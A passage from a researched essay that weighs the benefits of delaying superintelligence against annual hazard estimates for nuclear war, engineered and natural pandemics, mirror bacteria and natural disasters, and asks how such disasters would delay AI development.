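
Greenblatt estimates a 7% chance that AI takes over under Plan A, compared with 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a serious effort. These are personal judgements, and the difference is not due to time alone, because Plan A also includes heavy spending on safety and a slow, controlled increase in capability. Despite Plan A's lower estimated risk, he would put most effort into Plan C and the still weaker Plan D, in which a small team inside a company does what it can.

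These figures allow a comparison of Greenblatt's view with Bostrom's. A fall in risk from 75% to 7% over ten years is a drop of about 21% a year. With those numbers, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of almost nine years, even though it counts only people now alive. Greenblatt and Bostrom therefore disagree less than Bostrom's slogan about speed suggests, and mainly about whether the decade should begin before or after developers reach AGI.

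*AI 2040* proposes holding back superintelligence until 2040 and assumes that it would otherwise arrive in 2030. The AI Futures Project's November forecast makes an earlier date plausible. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028, the halt would have to last twelve years instead of ten.

Supporters of a long delay also disagree about what to restrict. In the AI Futures Project's main plan, computing power keeps growing while governments try to slow the improvement of algorithms. One contributor to the project would instead strictly limit computing power, which would also slow the improvement of algorithms. He thinks this alone might often gain 15 to 30 years. A stricter alternative, called Plan S, aims for more than 25 years. Supporters disagree about secrecy too. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should reveal "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their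 work, whereas the MIRI draft would stop researchers from sharing some discoveries because anyone could use them.

A delay of several decades would be worth much more than a delay of one decade only if people had a good use for the extra time. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest genetically engineering a team of exceptionally intelligent people to manage the transition to superintelligence. When a reader proposed raising the intelligence of the whole population, Kokotajlo replied that a large increase would almost certainly take more than 30 years and probably more than 60. He added that the enhanced people might build superintelligence faster.

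A longer halt is also more likely to collapse before it ends. With a 2% chance of failure each year, which is close to the failure rate of past treaties, a halt has an 82% chance of lasting ten years and a 55% chance of lasting thirty. If it failed after twenty years, the research from those years would still be useful, but the chips and algorithms that had accumulated in the meantime might make the next race faster than the one before the halt.

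### The cost of never building it

Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom answers that everyone now alive will also die if nobody builds it. He thinks giving it up would mean losing cures for disease and ageing, protection from other dangers, and a quality of life that people can hardly imagine.

The deaths count against a delay, and comparing them with the deaths from extinction gives a rough test of whether the delay is worthwhile. A year's delay could lead to at most about 62 million more deaths. Extinction would kill eight billion people, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by about eight points. Greenblatt's estimates of the chance of an AI takeover differ by 68 points between his best and worst plans, though some people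 might survive a takeover. This test counts only lives, and it favors hurrying because it assumes that a superintelligence would save everyone from its first day, which is impossible.

Much of the benefit might also come without superintelligence. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy in *AI 2040* roughly doubles every year during the slowdown, and only 8% of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers". The MIRI draft would give up more of that benefit, because it lets companies run existing models but stops them from training much better ones.

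Better medicine could also reduce the number of people who die during a delay. If treatments halved the death rate in Bostrom's model, the best delay for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 20% a year would rise from about seven years to ten. One online critic complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such progress is. Replying to a different reader, Bostrom agreed that advances in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer, but said they have been slow so far.

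Some people would not regard the loss of extreme longevity as a tragedy. Societies spend little on trying to make people live for centuries, and many religious and cultural traditions treat the wish for immortality as a mistake. Häggström points out that Bostrom wrote a whole book, *Deep Utopia* (2024), to argue that life could still be meaningful when machines do all the work, and he suspects that most readers would respond with "yuck". A world in which everyone dies in turn also differs from one in which everyone dies at once, because people who die in turn leave behind children, friends and work that others continue.

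If future generations count, giving up superintelligence permanently might be a far greater loss, because it could keep countless people from living much better lives. This is why even strong supporters of a halt often want it to end. Bostrom reads Yudkowsky and Soares as favouring superintelligence after a very long delay. He also warns that a temporary halt could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Each generation of leaders might find a reason to wait a little longer.

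But a ban that lasts too long is easier to correct than a launch that comes too early. People living under a ban could still change their minds if they had kept the knowledge needed to build superintelligence. The stricter the controls on research, the more of that knowledge they would have to recover first.

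## How likely nuclear war, pandemics and natural disasters are

The longer humanity goes without superintelligence, the more time there is in which a nuclear war or a pandemic could happen. Published estimates of these dangers differ by factors of ten or more, partly because they cover different events. For example, a 20% chance of a nuclear attack may refer to a single terrorist bomb, while a 0.1% chance of nuclear war may refer to a war that permanently ends civilisation.

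Four nuclear events need separate estimates:

- A single detonation in war might kill a few thousand people, or several hundred thousand in a large city.
- A large exchange would involve many weapons and kill tens of millions.
- A global catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity, now about 800 million people. That would take either a huge attack on cities or a severe nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail.
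- Extinction would require the famine or its aftermath to reach everyone, including people in the Arctic and on remote Pacific islands that nobody would have reason to bomb.

Estimates also cover different periods. The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, refuses to write "the probability of a nuclear war" at all, because the phrase makes no sense without a stated period. An annual hazard puts the estimates on one scale. If an event has a chance P of happening within T years, and the danger is the same every year, the annual hazard is

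h = −ln(1 − P) / T

A 5% chance over 20 years is therefore 0.0513 ÷ 20, or about 0.26% a year. Dividing 5% by 20 gives nearly the same answer, but this shortcut is inaccurate for large chances. For example, a 50% chance over 20 years is 3.5% a year, not 2.5%. The formula spreads the danger evenly over time, although most of it probably comes in a few tense weeks.

### Counting near misses

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. By the same 3/n rule of thumb used for an AI system's safety record, 81 years without nuclear use imply only that the annual chance of it is probably below 3.7%. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki are also a poor guide to today's risk, because they ended a world war in which only one country had the bomb and it did not have to fear nuclear retaliation.

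Near misses provide more data. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war. In one, during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the commander ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. By other accounts, Arkhipov only helped calm the commander, and the submarine never came close to firing.

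Historians disagree in the same way about many of the other incidents, which is why Baum and colleagues do not turn their list into a probability. That probability depends almost entirely on how close the incidents came to causing a nuclear war. If each had a 1% chance of starting one, 60 incidents in 72 years would mean a risk of about 0.8% a year. If each had a 0.1% chance, the risk would be 0.08% a year. The absence of a nuclear war since 1945 does little to show which figure is closer, because the chance of avoiding one would have been 55% at the higher risk and 94% at the lower. Governments may also be keeping other incidents secret.

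### Modelling chains of events

Analysts can instead divide the path to war into steps and estimate each one. In a 2008 model that Baum and colleagues describe, Hellman considered a repeat of the Cuban crisis. He multiplied four numbers:

- a 6% annual rate of events that could start such a crisis
- a 33% chance that one of these events becomes a crisis
- a 10–50% chance that the crisis leads somebody to use a nuclear weapon
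- a 10–50% chance that this escalates into full-scale war

Hellman's estimate is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. He used history to estimate the rate of initiating events and their chance of becoming a crisis, though he had only three events to work with. The two stages of escalation have no historical record, so he had to assume a range for their probabilities.

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) studied another route to nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. They used a fault tree, an engineering diagram that shows how separate failures could combine to cause an accident.

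The tree follows the American warning procedure. When a sensor picks up a possible missile, operators hold a conference to investigate. If a different kind of sensor confirms the signal, they hold a more serious one to assess the threat. If they then have high confidence that the attack is real, they brief the president, who may have only minutes to decide. Each year from 1977 to 1983, the United States held between 43 and 255 initial conferences and at most two threat assessments. No American alarm is known to have reached the president as an apparent attack. In 1995 a Norwegian research rocket triggered an alarm that reached Russia's president, who did not launch.

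Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The median risk was 0.9% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. At a constant 0.9% a year, the chance of such a war within a century would be about 60%. If leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3% a year. In the main version, about half of the risk comes from crises, although a three-week crisis every fifty years would take up only about 0.1% of the time.

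The interval is so wide because the most important step has hardly ever happened. Barrett and colleagues start by treating every probability that a leader would launch as equally likely, then adjust for the known cases. There is only one, and it didn't lead to a launch, so the average estimate is still one in three, which may well be too high. But the model also leaves out many ways a war could start, and its false-alarm figures were already thirty years old in 2013. Hellman's rough estimate of 1% a year for all causes is close to the median, but this is weak confirmation because Barrett and colleagues borrowed his estimate of how often crises occur.

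The later model by Baum and colleagues is more complete. It has 14 scenarios, in which a state either knowingly strikes first or strikes because it wrongly believes it is already under nuclear attack. Adding the scenarios would give a total hazard, but each would need an estimated rate and chance of escalation, and Baum and colleagues think those estimates would largely be guesses at this stage.

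Such models are more useful for comparing remedies, because errors that affect every option partly cancel out. Barrett and colleagues found that the median hazard would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, giving leaders more time to identify a false alarm.

### Asking experts and forecasters

The remaining method is to ask people who have studied the subject or who have a good forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute has run the largest of these exercises. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields made forecasts, discussed them in teams and tried to change one another's minds. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters,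 who typically spent nine hours on their answers.

The table gives the median forecasts. The figure for 10 million deaths is from the 2024 survey and the others are from the tournament. The annual hazards assume periods of 8, 20 and 78 years.

| Event | Deadline | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts, per year | Superforecasters, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people in a single event | 2030 | 4.5% | 4% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
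| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people within five years | 2045 | 5% | 1% | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2100 | 8% | 4% | 0.11% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear weapons leave fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.007% | 0.001% |

Experts and superforecasters nearly agreed on the chance of a single nuclear detonation, though only four nuclear experts answered that question. They disagreed much more about extinction. Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of a global catastrophe suggests that experts expected about one nuclear catastrophe in 15 to end in extinction, and superforecasters about one in 54. The main reason appears to be disagreement about nuclear winter. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a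 global war would.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, put the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe by 2120 at about one in 1,000 in *The Precipice* (2020). That is about 0.001% a year, close to the superforecasters' figure for extinction. Existential catastrophe includes more than extinction, so his estimate is slightly more optimistic than theirs.

Medians can hide large disagreements. The middle half of the experts in the 2024 survey put the chance of 10 million deaths by 2045 between 1% and 18.5%, or roughly 0.05% to 1% a year. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes an extreme case. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear attack on London in the following month. Their answers ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, a ratio of four million to one.

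The answers to different questions are not always consistent either. The superforecasters' annual hazard is about the same for 10 million deaths as for 800 million, though the smaller disaster must be at least as likely. The groups had different members and the surveys were two years apart, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

The specialists' answers in 2024 have a similar problem. Their medians were 1% for a deliberate nuclear attack by 2030 and 1.3% for an inadvertent one. If those rates continued, the chance of either by 2045 would be roughly 8%. The median expert would also quadruple the estimated chance of 10 million deaths after a deliberate attack and triple it after an inadvertent one, raising it to between 15% and 20%. Together these answers imply that the chance of 10 million deaths by 2045 is no more than about 1.5%, not 5%. The 5% figure is therefore a rough estimate,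 even though medians from different questions need not describe any one person's views and some experts may expect the danger to grow after 2030.

It is also hard to tell which group to believe. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. But accuracy about events that happen often is only weak evidence of accuracy about events that have never happened.

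Other surveys have produced higher figures, usually for smaller events. In 2005 the median answer among 79 security experts polled for Senator Richard Lugar was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2% a year. No attack followed, but that alone does not prove the estimate wrong, since it implied an 80% chance of no attack. Barrett and colleagues suspect that the survey's design pushed the answers up. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 0.35% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin that year, according to the site's *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*. They thought a conflict was most likely to become nuclear through an accident or a false alarm.

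### What changed in 2025 and 2026

All these forecasts are at least two years old, and arms control has weakened since then. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, so neither side could fully check the other's compliance by the time the treaty expired.

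Now that New START has expired, the United States and Russia can legally move warheads from storage onto existing missiles. This would make a war deadlier, but its effect on the chance of war is less clear. It could also lead China, which has been enlarging its much smaller arsenal, to build faster. Many of the more worried respondents in the 2024 survey already cited weakening arms control as a reason for their answers, so raising their estimates because the treaty expired would partly count the same danger twice.

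The survey gives some indication of how other recent events might affect the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days. The median expert had given a 20% chance of a conflict between them that killed 500 people by 2030, and thought it would raise the risk by about 40%. The 2025 fighting appears to have killed fewer than 500. The experts also thought that an Iranian nuclear weapon would raise the risk by half. The air strikes of June 2025 damaged Iran's nuclear sites, but may have made its leaders want a weapon more. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing. The experts thought that tests by countries other than North Korea would raise the risk slightly.

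Nobody has combined these changes into a new estimate. If together they made a catastrophe 50% more likely, the experts' estimate of the annual risk of 10 million deaths would rise from 0.26% to 0.38%. The median expert thought that a conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. The experts also thought that six policy measures, including a secure communications network for leaders and reviews of safeguards against accidental use, would together halve it. All these adjustments are smaller than the fivefold gap between the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates.

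### Engineered pandemics

There is even less historical evidence about engineered pandemics. The best-known pandemic that people might have caused is the 1977 influenza, which may have killed about 700,000. The virus was so similar to strains from the 1950s that many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. But nobody had engineered it, and a pathogen designed to be deadlier could behave very differently.

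The Forecasting Research Institute asked about engineered pathogens in a separate survey from its main tournament, because discussing them in detail might have spread dangerous ideas. Superforecasters gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and experts gave 3%, or 0.01% and 0.04% a year. For extinction, the figures were 0.01% and 1%. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates a one-in-30 chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic within a century. That is 0.034% a year, more than 250 times the superforecasters' annual figure for extinction.

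AI could raise these numbers by giving more people the skills to make a pathogen. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* describes a 2025 survey in which the institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain levels of performance, such as matching a team of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The institute then found that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had already matched a team of experts on that test, years earlier than most respondents had predicted.

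The survey also covered protections built into AI models and a legal requirement that synthetic DNA companies screen their customers and orders. Respondents thought these two safeguards together would bring the risk back close to its original level in scenarios where AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza, according to the institute's longer account, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

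A randomised trial suggests that AI models' high scores on written tests may not translate into much help in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Roughly half could use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group.

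The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of those without AI. None of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.6. The results are therefore consistent with AI hindering participants slightly, having no effect or helping them substantially.

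The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most beginners into virologists, but much weaker evidence that AI adds no danger. Only four people in the AI group and five in the other completed the core tasks, so AI would have had to raise the completion rate about two and a half times for the difference to be statistically significant. AI might also be more useful to a trained biologist who lacks one particular skill than to the beginners in the trial. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and no comparable trial has tested the newer ones.

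The experts' estimate of 1.5% a year is thus probably too high for the models of 2025, because it relied on a written test, but nobody knows whether it is too high for those of late 2026. It also describes a much smaller disaster than a global catastrophe. The survey's threshold was 100,000 deaths, whereas a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people. Even Covid caused only about 15 million deaths in its first two years, according to the World Health Organization, or about 0.2% of humanity. If one in 100 human-caused epidemics above the survey's threshold killed a tenth of humanity, a 1.5% annual risk of such an epidemic would mean a 0.015% annual risk of the catastrophe.

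### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are a possible danger that none of these surveys covered. Many molecules in living things can exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, but life uses only one form of each. For example, all known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody has made one, but chemists have made mirror versions of some proteins.

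In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror life, wrote in the journal *Science* that nobody should create it. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that control ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack it. It could then spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and crops. It might not find enough food, since it could not digest many ordinary nutrients, but the group thought it could live on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images.

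The scientists thought that making mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and gave no probability of a disaster. A constant annual probability would describe this danger badly, because the danger is close to zero now and would rise suddenly once someone had the necessary technology. To illustrate, suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody makes mirror bacteria within the next 50 years, and a 10% chance that the bacteria would then cause a global catastrophe. The total risk is 1%, and if all of it comes after the first ten years, it averages about 0.025% a year over the remaining 40, similar to the forecasts for engineered pandemics. Unlike the risk of engineered pandemics, it could stay at zero if governments agreed to stop the research before anyone had succeeded.

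### Natural disasters

Humanity's long survival limits how high the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, could plausibly be. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated this limit in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). If the annual chance of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving T years is about e^(−μT). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, which would be very unlikely if μ were high.

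| Annual chance of extinction | Survival period | Chance of surviving that long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*) | Less than 1 in a million |
| 1 in 87,000 | 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*) | 10% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 10% |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the rate of human extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000 a year and probably below one in 87,000. The survival record of the whole human genus suggests a rate below one in 870,000, or about 0.0001% a year. That figure also assumes that our ancestors faced similar dangers and were about as good at surviving them.

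Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the effect of survivorship bias and found that it was unlikely to change their limits much. The bias arises because people can only observe a history in which they survived, so their survival might be weak evidence of how dangerous that history was. If many planets had intelligent life and most of it died out early, the survivors would all look back on a long and peaceful past. The researchers also compared their limits with evidence that does not depend on human survival, such as the extinction rates of other mammals. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which agrees well with the lower rates in the table.

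The argument does not cover nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens, because neither existed for almost all of the 200,000 years our ancestors survived. It only partly covers natural pandemics, because infectious diseases are old but dense cities and air travel, which help them spread, are newer, as are vaccines and antibiotics.

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a natural pandemic at one in 10,000 over a century. *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk* objects that most imaginable events are far less likely than that to destroy humanity, so the figure needs an argument to support it. The objection is reasonable but makes little difference to the total, since Ord's estimate is only 0.0001% a year. The tournament's forecasts don't resolve the disagreement, because its question about extinction from natural causes excluded disease, as *Variation in the extinction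 risk predictions* explains.

Natural disasters are more likely to cause a global catastrophe than extinction. The Black Death of the fourteenth century probably killed more than a tenth of humanity. One such pandemic in about 700 years suggests a 0.14% chance a year. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that a natural pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, which is 0.013% a year. This tenfold lower risk is plausible because antibiotics now cure plague and public health is much better, but a new virus could spread across the world in weeks.

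Volcanoes and asteroids pose less risk. Geologists estimate that the largest class of eruption happens about once every 17,000 years, or a chance of about 0.006% a year. The chance of a catastrophe is lower, because not every such eruption would kill a tenth of humanity. An asteroid at least a kilometre wide strikes the Earth about once every 500,000 years. Astronomers have found more than 90% of the asteroids of this size that come near the Earth, and none of those is on course to hit it in the next century.

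### Annual hazards by cause and severity

The table's ranges for nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics run from the superforecasters' median to the experts' median. The exception is the range for smaller epidemics, which shows how AI changed the experts' estimate. The true hazards could easily lie outside these ranges. The figures leave out mirror bacteria and do not specifically account for a war caused by the AI race. They also treat the dangers as separate, although a nuclear war could make a pandemic more likely by destroying hospitals and laboratories.

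| Cause | Smaller disaster | At least a tenth of humanity dies | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.05–0.26% (10 million deaths) | 0.05–0.11% | 0.001–0.007% |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.3–1.5% (100,000 deaths, any human-caused epidemic) | 0.01–0.04% | 0.0001–0.013% |
| Natural pandemic | No comparable estimate | About 0.013% | About 0.0001% (Ord, existential catastrophe) |
| Volcanoes, asteroids and other natural disasters | No comparable estimate | Below 0.006% | Probably below 0.0001% |
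| All of these | Not comparable | About 0.08–0.16% | About 0.001–0.02% |

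## Whether a catastrophe would end AI development or only postpone it

A disaster would permanently prevent superintelligence only if it killed everyone or left survivors who could never rebuild an advanced chip industry. Any other disaster would delay superintelligence for a period that depended on what was destroyed and how quickly people could replace it.

### What frontier AI needs

The factories that make advanced processors are the most obvious weak point. According to the website Vision of Humanity, Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips in the early 2020s, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, had 64% of the market for contract chipmaking in 2024. *The Global Microchip Conflict* (Harit and Budania, 2026) links Taiwan's position to the widening gap between the cost of designing a chip and the cost of making one. NVIDIA and many other companies design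 chips but pay another company to make them.

| Need | Where it is concentrated | How hard it would be to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced processors | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan, with a newer factory in Arizona | Years to build factories, and longer to run them well |
| The most advanced lithography machines | ASML in the Netherlands, which buys its mirrors from Germany | No other company makes them |
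| High-bandwidth memory | Three companies, two of them South Korean | Years |
| Skilled people | About 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies, and chip engineers clustered in Taiwan | Years of training, if teachers survive |
| Capital | A few very large companies, mainly American and Chinese | Depends on the state of the economy |
| Data centres | Many sites, with most of the capacity in the United States and China | A year or two each, if chips are available |
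| Electricity | Almost every country | Easier than the rest |

An invader could not simply seize TSMC's factories and run them. The factories rely on constant contact with foreign suppliers, and Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that an attack would make them "non-operable". According to Fortune (2023), Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, agrees that they could hardly run without imported parts, gases and chemicals. Factories elsewhere also use materials from Taiwan, so they could not easily replace its lost production.

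Electricity is a smaller problem. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 100 megawatts, which one medium-sized power station can supply. Even during the recent boom, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the shortage was of chips, not power, according to Stratechery.

Existing chips would reduce the effect of losing the factories. The world has about 20 million frontier AI chips. If only 1% of them survived a disaster and performed like H100s, those 200,000 could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in less than four months, provided somebody could gather and power them. But if half of the chips failed every three years, only a tenth of the survivors would remain after ten years and a hundredth after twenty. Chips kept switched off might last longer.

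Knowledge is harder to destroy. Companies guard the weights of their best models, but people all over the world have downloaded weaker ones, along with the research papers that explain how to train them. However, those papers leave out much of what chip engineers know, because the engineers learn it on the job.

### Rough delays for four disasters

The next table lists guesses of how much later superintelligence would arrive because of each disaster. Nuclear war has two rows because the delay depends heavily on how severe the nuclear winter would be.

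| Disaster | Main losses | What survives | Guess at the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| War over Taiwan | Most production of advanced chips | Nearly all existing chips, models and researchers | None to 5 years |
| Large US–Russian nuclear exchange, mild nuclear winter | Many large cities, companies and data centres | Industry in other regions, some chips, published models and methods | 10–40 years |
| The same exchange, severe nuclear winter | Most of humanity and the world economy | About a billion people, scattered equipment, published methods | 50–200 years |
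| Pandemic that kills half of humanity | Half of the skilled workforce | Nearly all equipment and records | 5–20 years |
| Pandemic that kills 99.9% | Almost every specialist and all complex industry | Buildings, books and decaying equipment | Centuries to millennia, perhaps for ever |

### A war over Taiwan

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of world output (Insurance Journal, 2026). Taiwan would lose 40% of its output, South Korea 23%, China 11% and the United States 6.6%, according to Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*. In an earlier version of the analysis, published in The Columbian, production of goods that need the most advanced chips would fall by 60% in a blockade and 85% in a war. The war figure is higher because fighting would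 also cut off much of South Korea's production.

These are large losses, but AI could keep improving without more chips. Suppose that in normal years developers use four times as much computation each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that effective computing power grows twelvefold. If the war stopped computation from growing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, progress would continue at 44% of its usual speed (ln 3 ÷ ln 12). A five-year disruption would then delay AI by almost three years. If algorithms also stopped improving, because researchers had too few chips for experiments, the delay would be the full five years.

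It is uncertain how long the disruption would last. One estimate is that other manufacturers would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC. A much more pessimistic estimate is that world chip production would stay at the level of the early 2000s for about 15 years, but that estimate was made in 2022, before TSMC's Arizona factory opened.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) puts the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, and the chance that such a war would delay AGI past 2042 at about 75%. Together, these give a 30% chance that war causes AGI to miss that date. But a war that delays AGI by a few years can push it past a deadline only if it would otherwise have arrived shortly before. If automated AI researchers arrive in 2027, which the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought probable in their November 2026 update, developers may already have most of the chips they need, and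 a war over Taiwan might come too late to make much difference.

### How war could speed up AI

War might even bring superintelligence forward. A government that expected AI to decide the outcome could merge the leading companies, take over chips that now serve customers and waive safety reviews. If a tenth of a country's AI chips were training frontier models and the government raised the share to half, training would get five times as much computing power, equal to about fourteen months of growth at the usual rate of fourfold a year.

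The Manhattan Project is the usual precedent for war speeding up research. The United States began full-scale work on the atomic bomb in 1942 and used two bombs in 1945, after spending far more than it would have in peacetime. However, no enemy could bomb the project's factories. In a war between the United States and China, each would have reason to sabotage the other's data centres and chip plants, and the fighting would compete with AI research for electricity, engineers and money.

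A war could therefore speed up AI if it were short and left data centres intact, but would slow it down if it were long and destroyed them. In either case, less time and attention would probably go to alignment.

### Famine after a nuclear war

Most deaths from a large nuclear exchange would come from hunger, if the best-known estimates are right. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how much food each country would have after a war. In these models, soot from burning cities stays in the stratosphere for years because no rain washes it out there.

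| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

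The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan. The last describes a war between Russia and the United States and its allies, with bombs also falling on China. That war would cool the world's farmland by up to 15°C and cut the calories from major crops by about 90% three to four years later. The estimates use 2010 populations, which totaled 6.7 billion people in the countries studied.

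The number of deaths depends on what people do as well as on the weather. Xia and colleagues assume that international food trade stops, that stored food runs out by the end of the first year, and that farmers give half of their animals' grain to people. They also assume that each country feeds as many people as it can keep alive and gives the rest nothing. With 47 million tonnes of soot, everyone could still be fed if people ate all of the animals' grain, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally worldwide. Many of the 2.5 billion deaths in that scenario would therefore result from the collapse of trade. With 150 million tonnes, no amount of sharing would prevent mass starvation.

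Xia and colleagues leave out hardier crops, greenhouses and foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms, which makes their estimates too high. But they also leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and damage from ultraviolet light, which has the opposite effect. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), which relies on the same famine figures, finds that the largest war would change the number of skin-cancer deaths by only about 1,100 over a century.

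### Whether the soot would rise

The main scientific dispute is about the soot. Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that researchers broadly agree that the world would cool if a lot of soot reached the upper atmosphere, but disagree about how much would get there. Most scientists at universities and civilian agencies expect severe cooling, while most at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, do not.

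Ross sides with the university scientists and argues that the weapons laboratories have an interest in playing down the danger, because nuclear winter would make a first strike suicidal. This motive is a reason to check the laboratories' work carefully, but we can't tell from it whose model of a burning city is right. Ross accepts that criticism of the university scientists is sometimes fair.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by Congress, found large uncertainties at every step from the explosion to the famine. The committee did no modelling of its own. Modern cities may burn differently from those of the 1940s, a blast can put out fires as well as start them, and rain may remove much of the soot before it rises high enough. At a public presentation, committee members urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases, according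 to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

The largest scenario in the famine study looks extreme, with 4,400 warheads hitting cities and industrial areas. New START allowed the United States and Russia to deploy only about 3,100 between them. The National Academies committee suggests 2,000 warheads for a large war and thinks a country would be more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it. If soot were proportional to the number of warheads, 2,000 would produce about 68 million tonnes. A straight line between the last two rows of the table then gives about three billion people without food. The number of people without food would be lower if many warheads hit missile silos in open country, and could be far lower if the weapons laboratories are right. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own assessment in 2027.

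### AI development after a nuclear war

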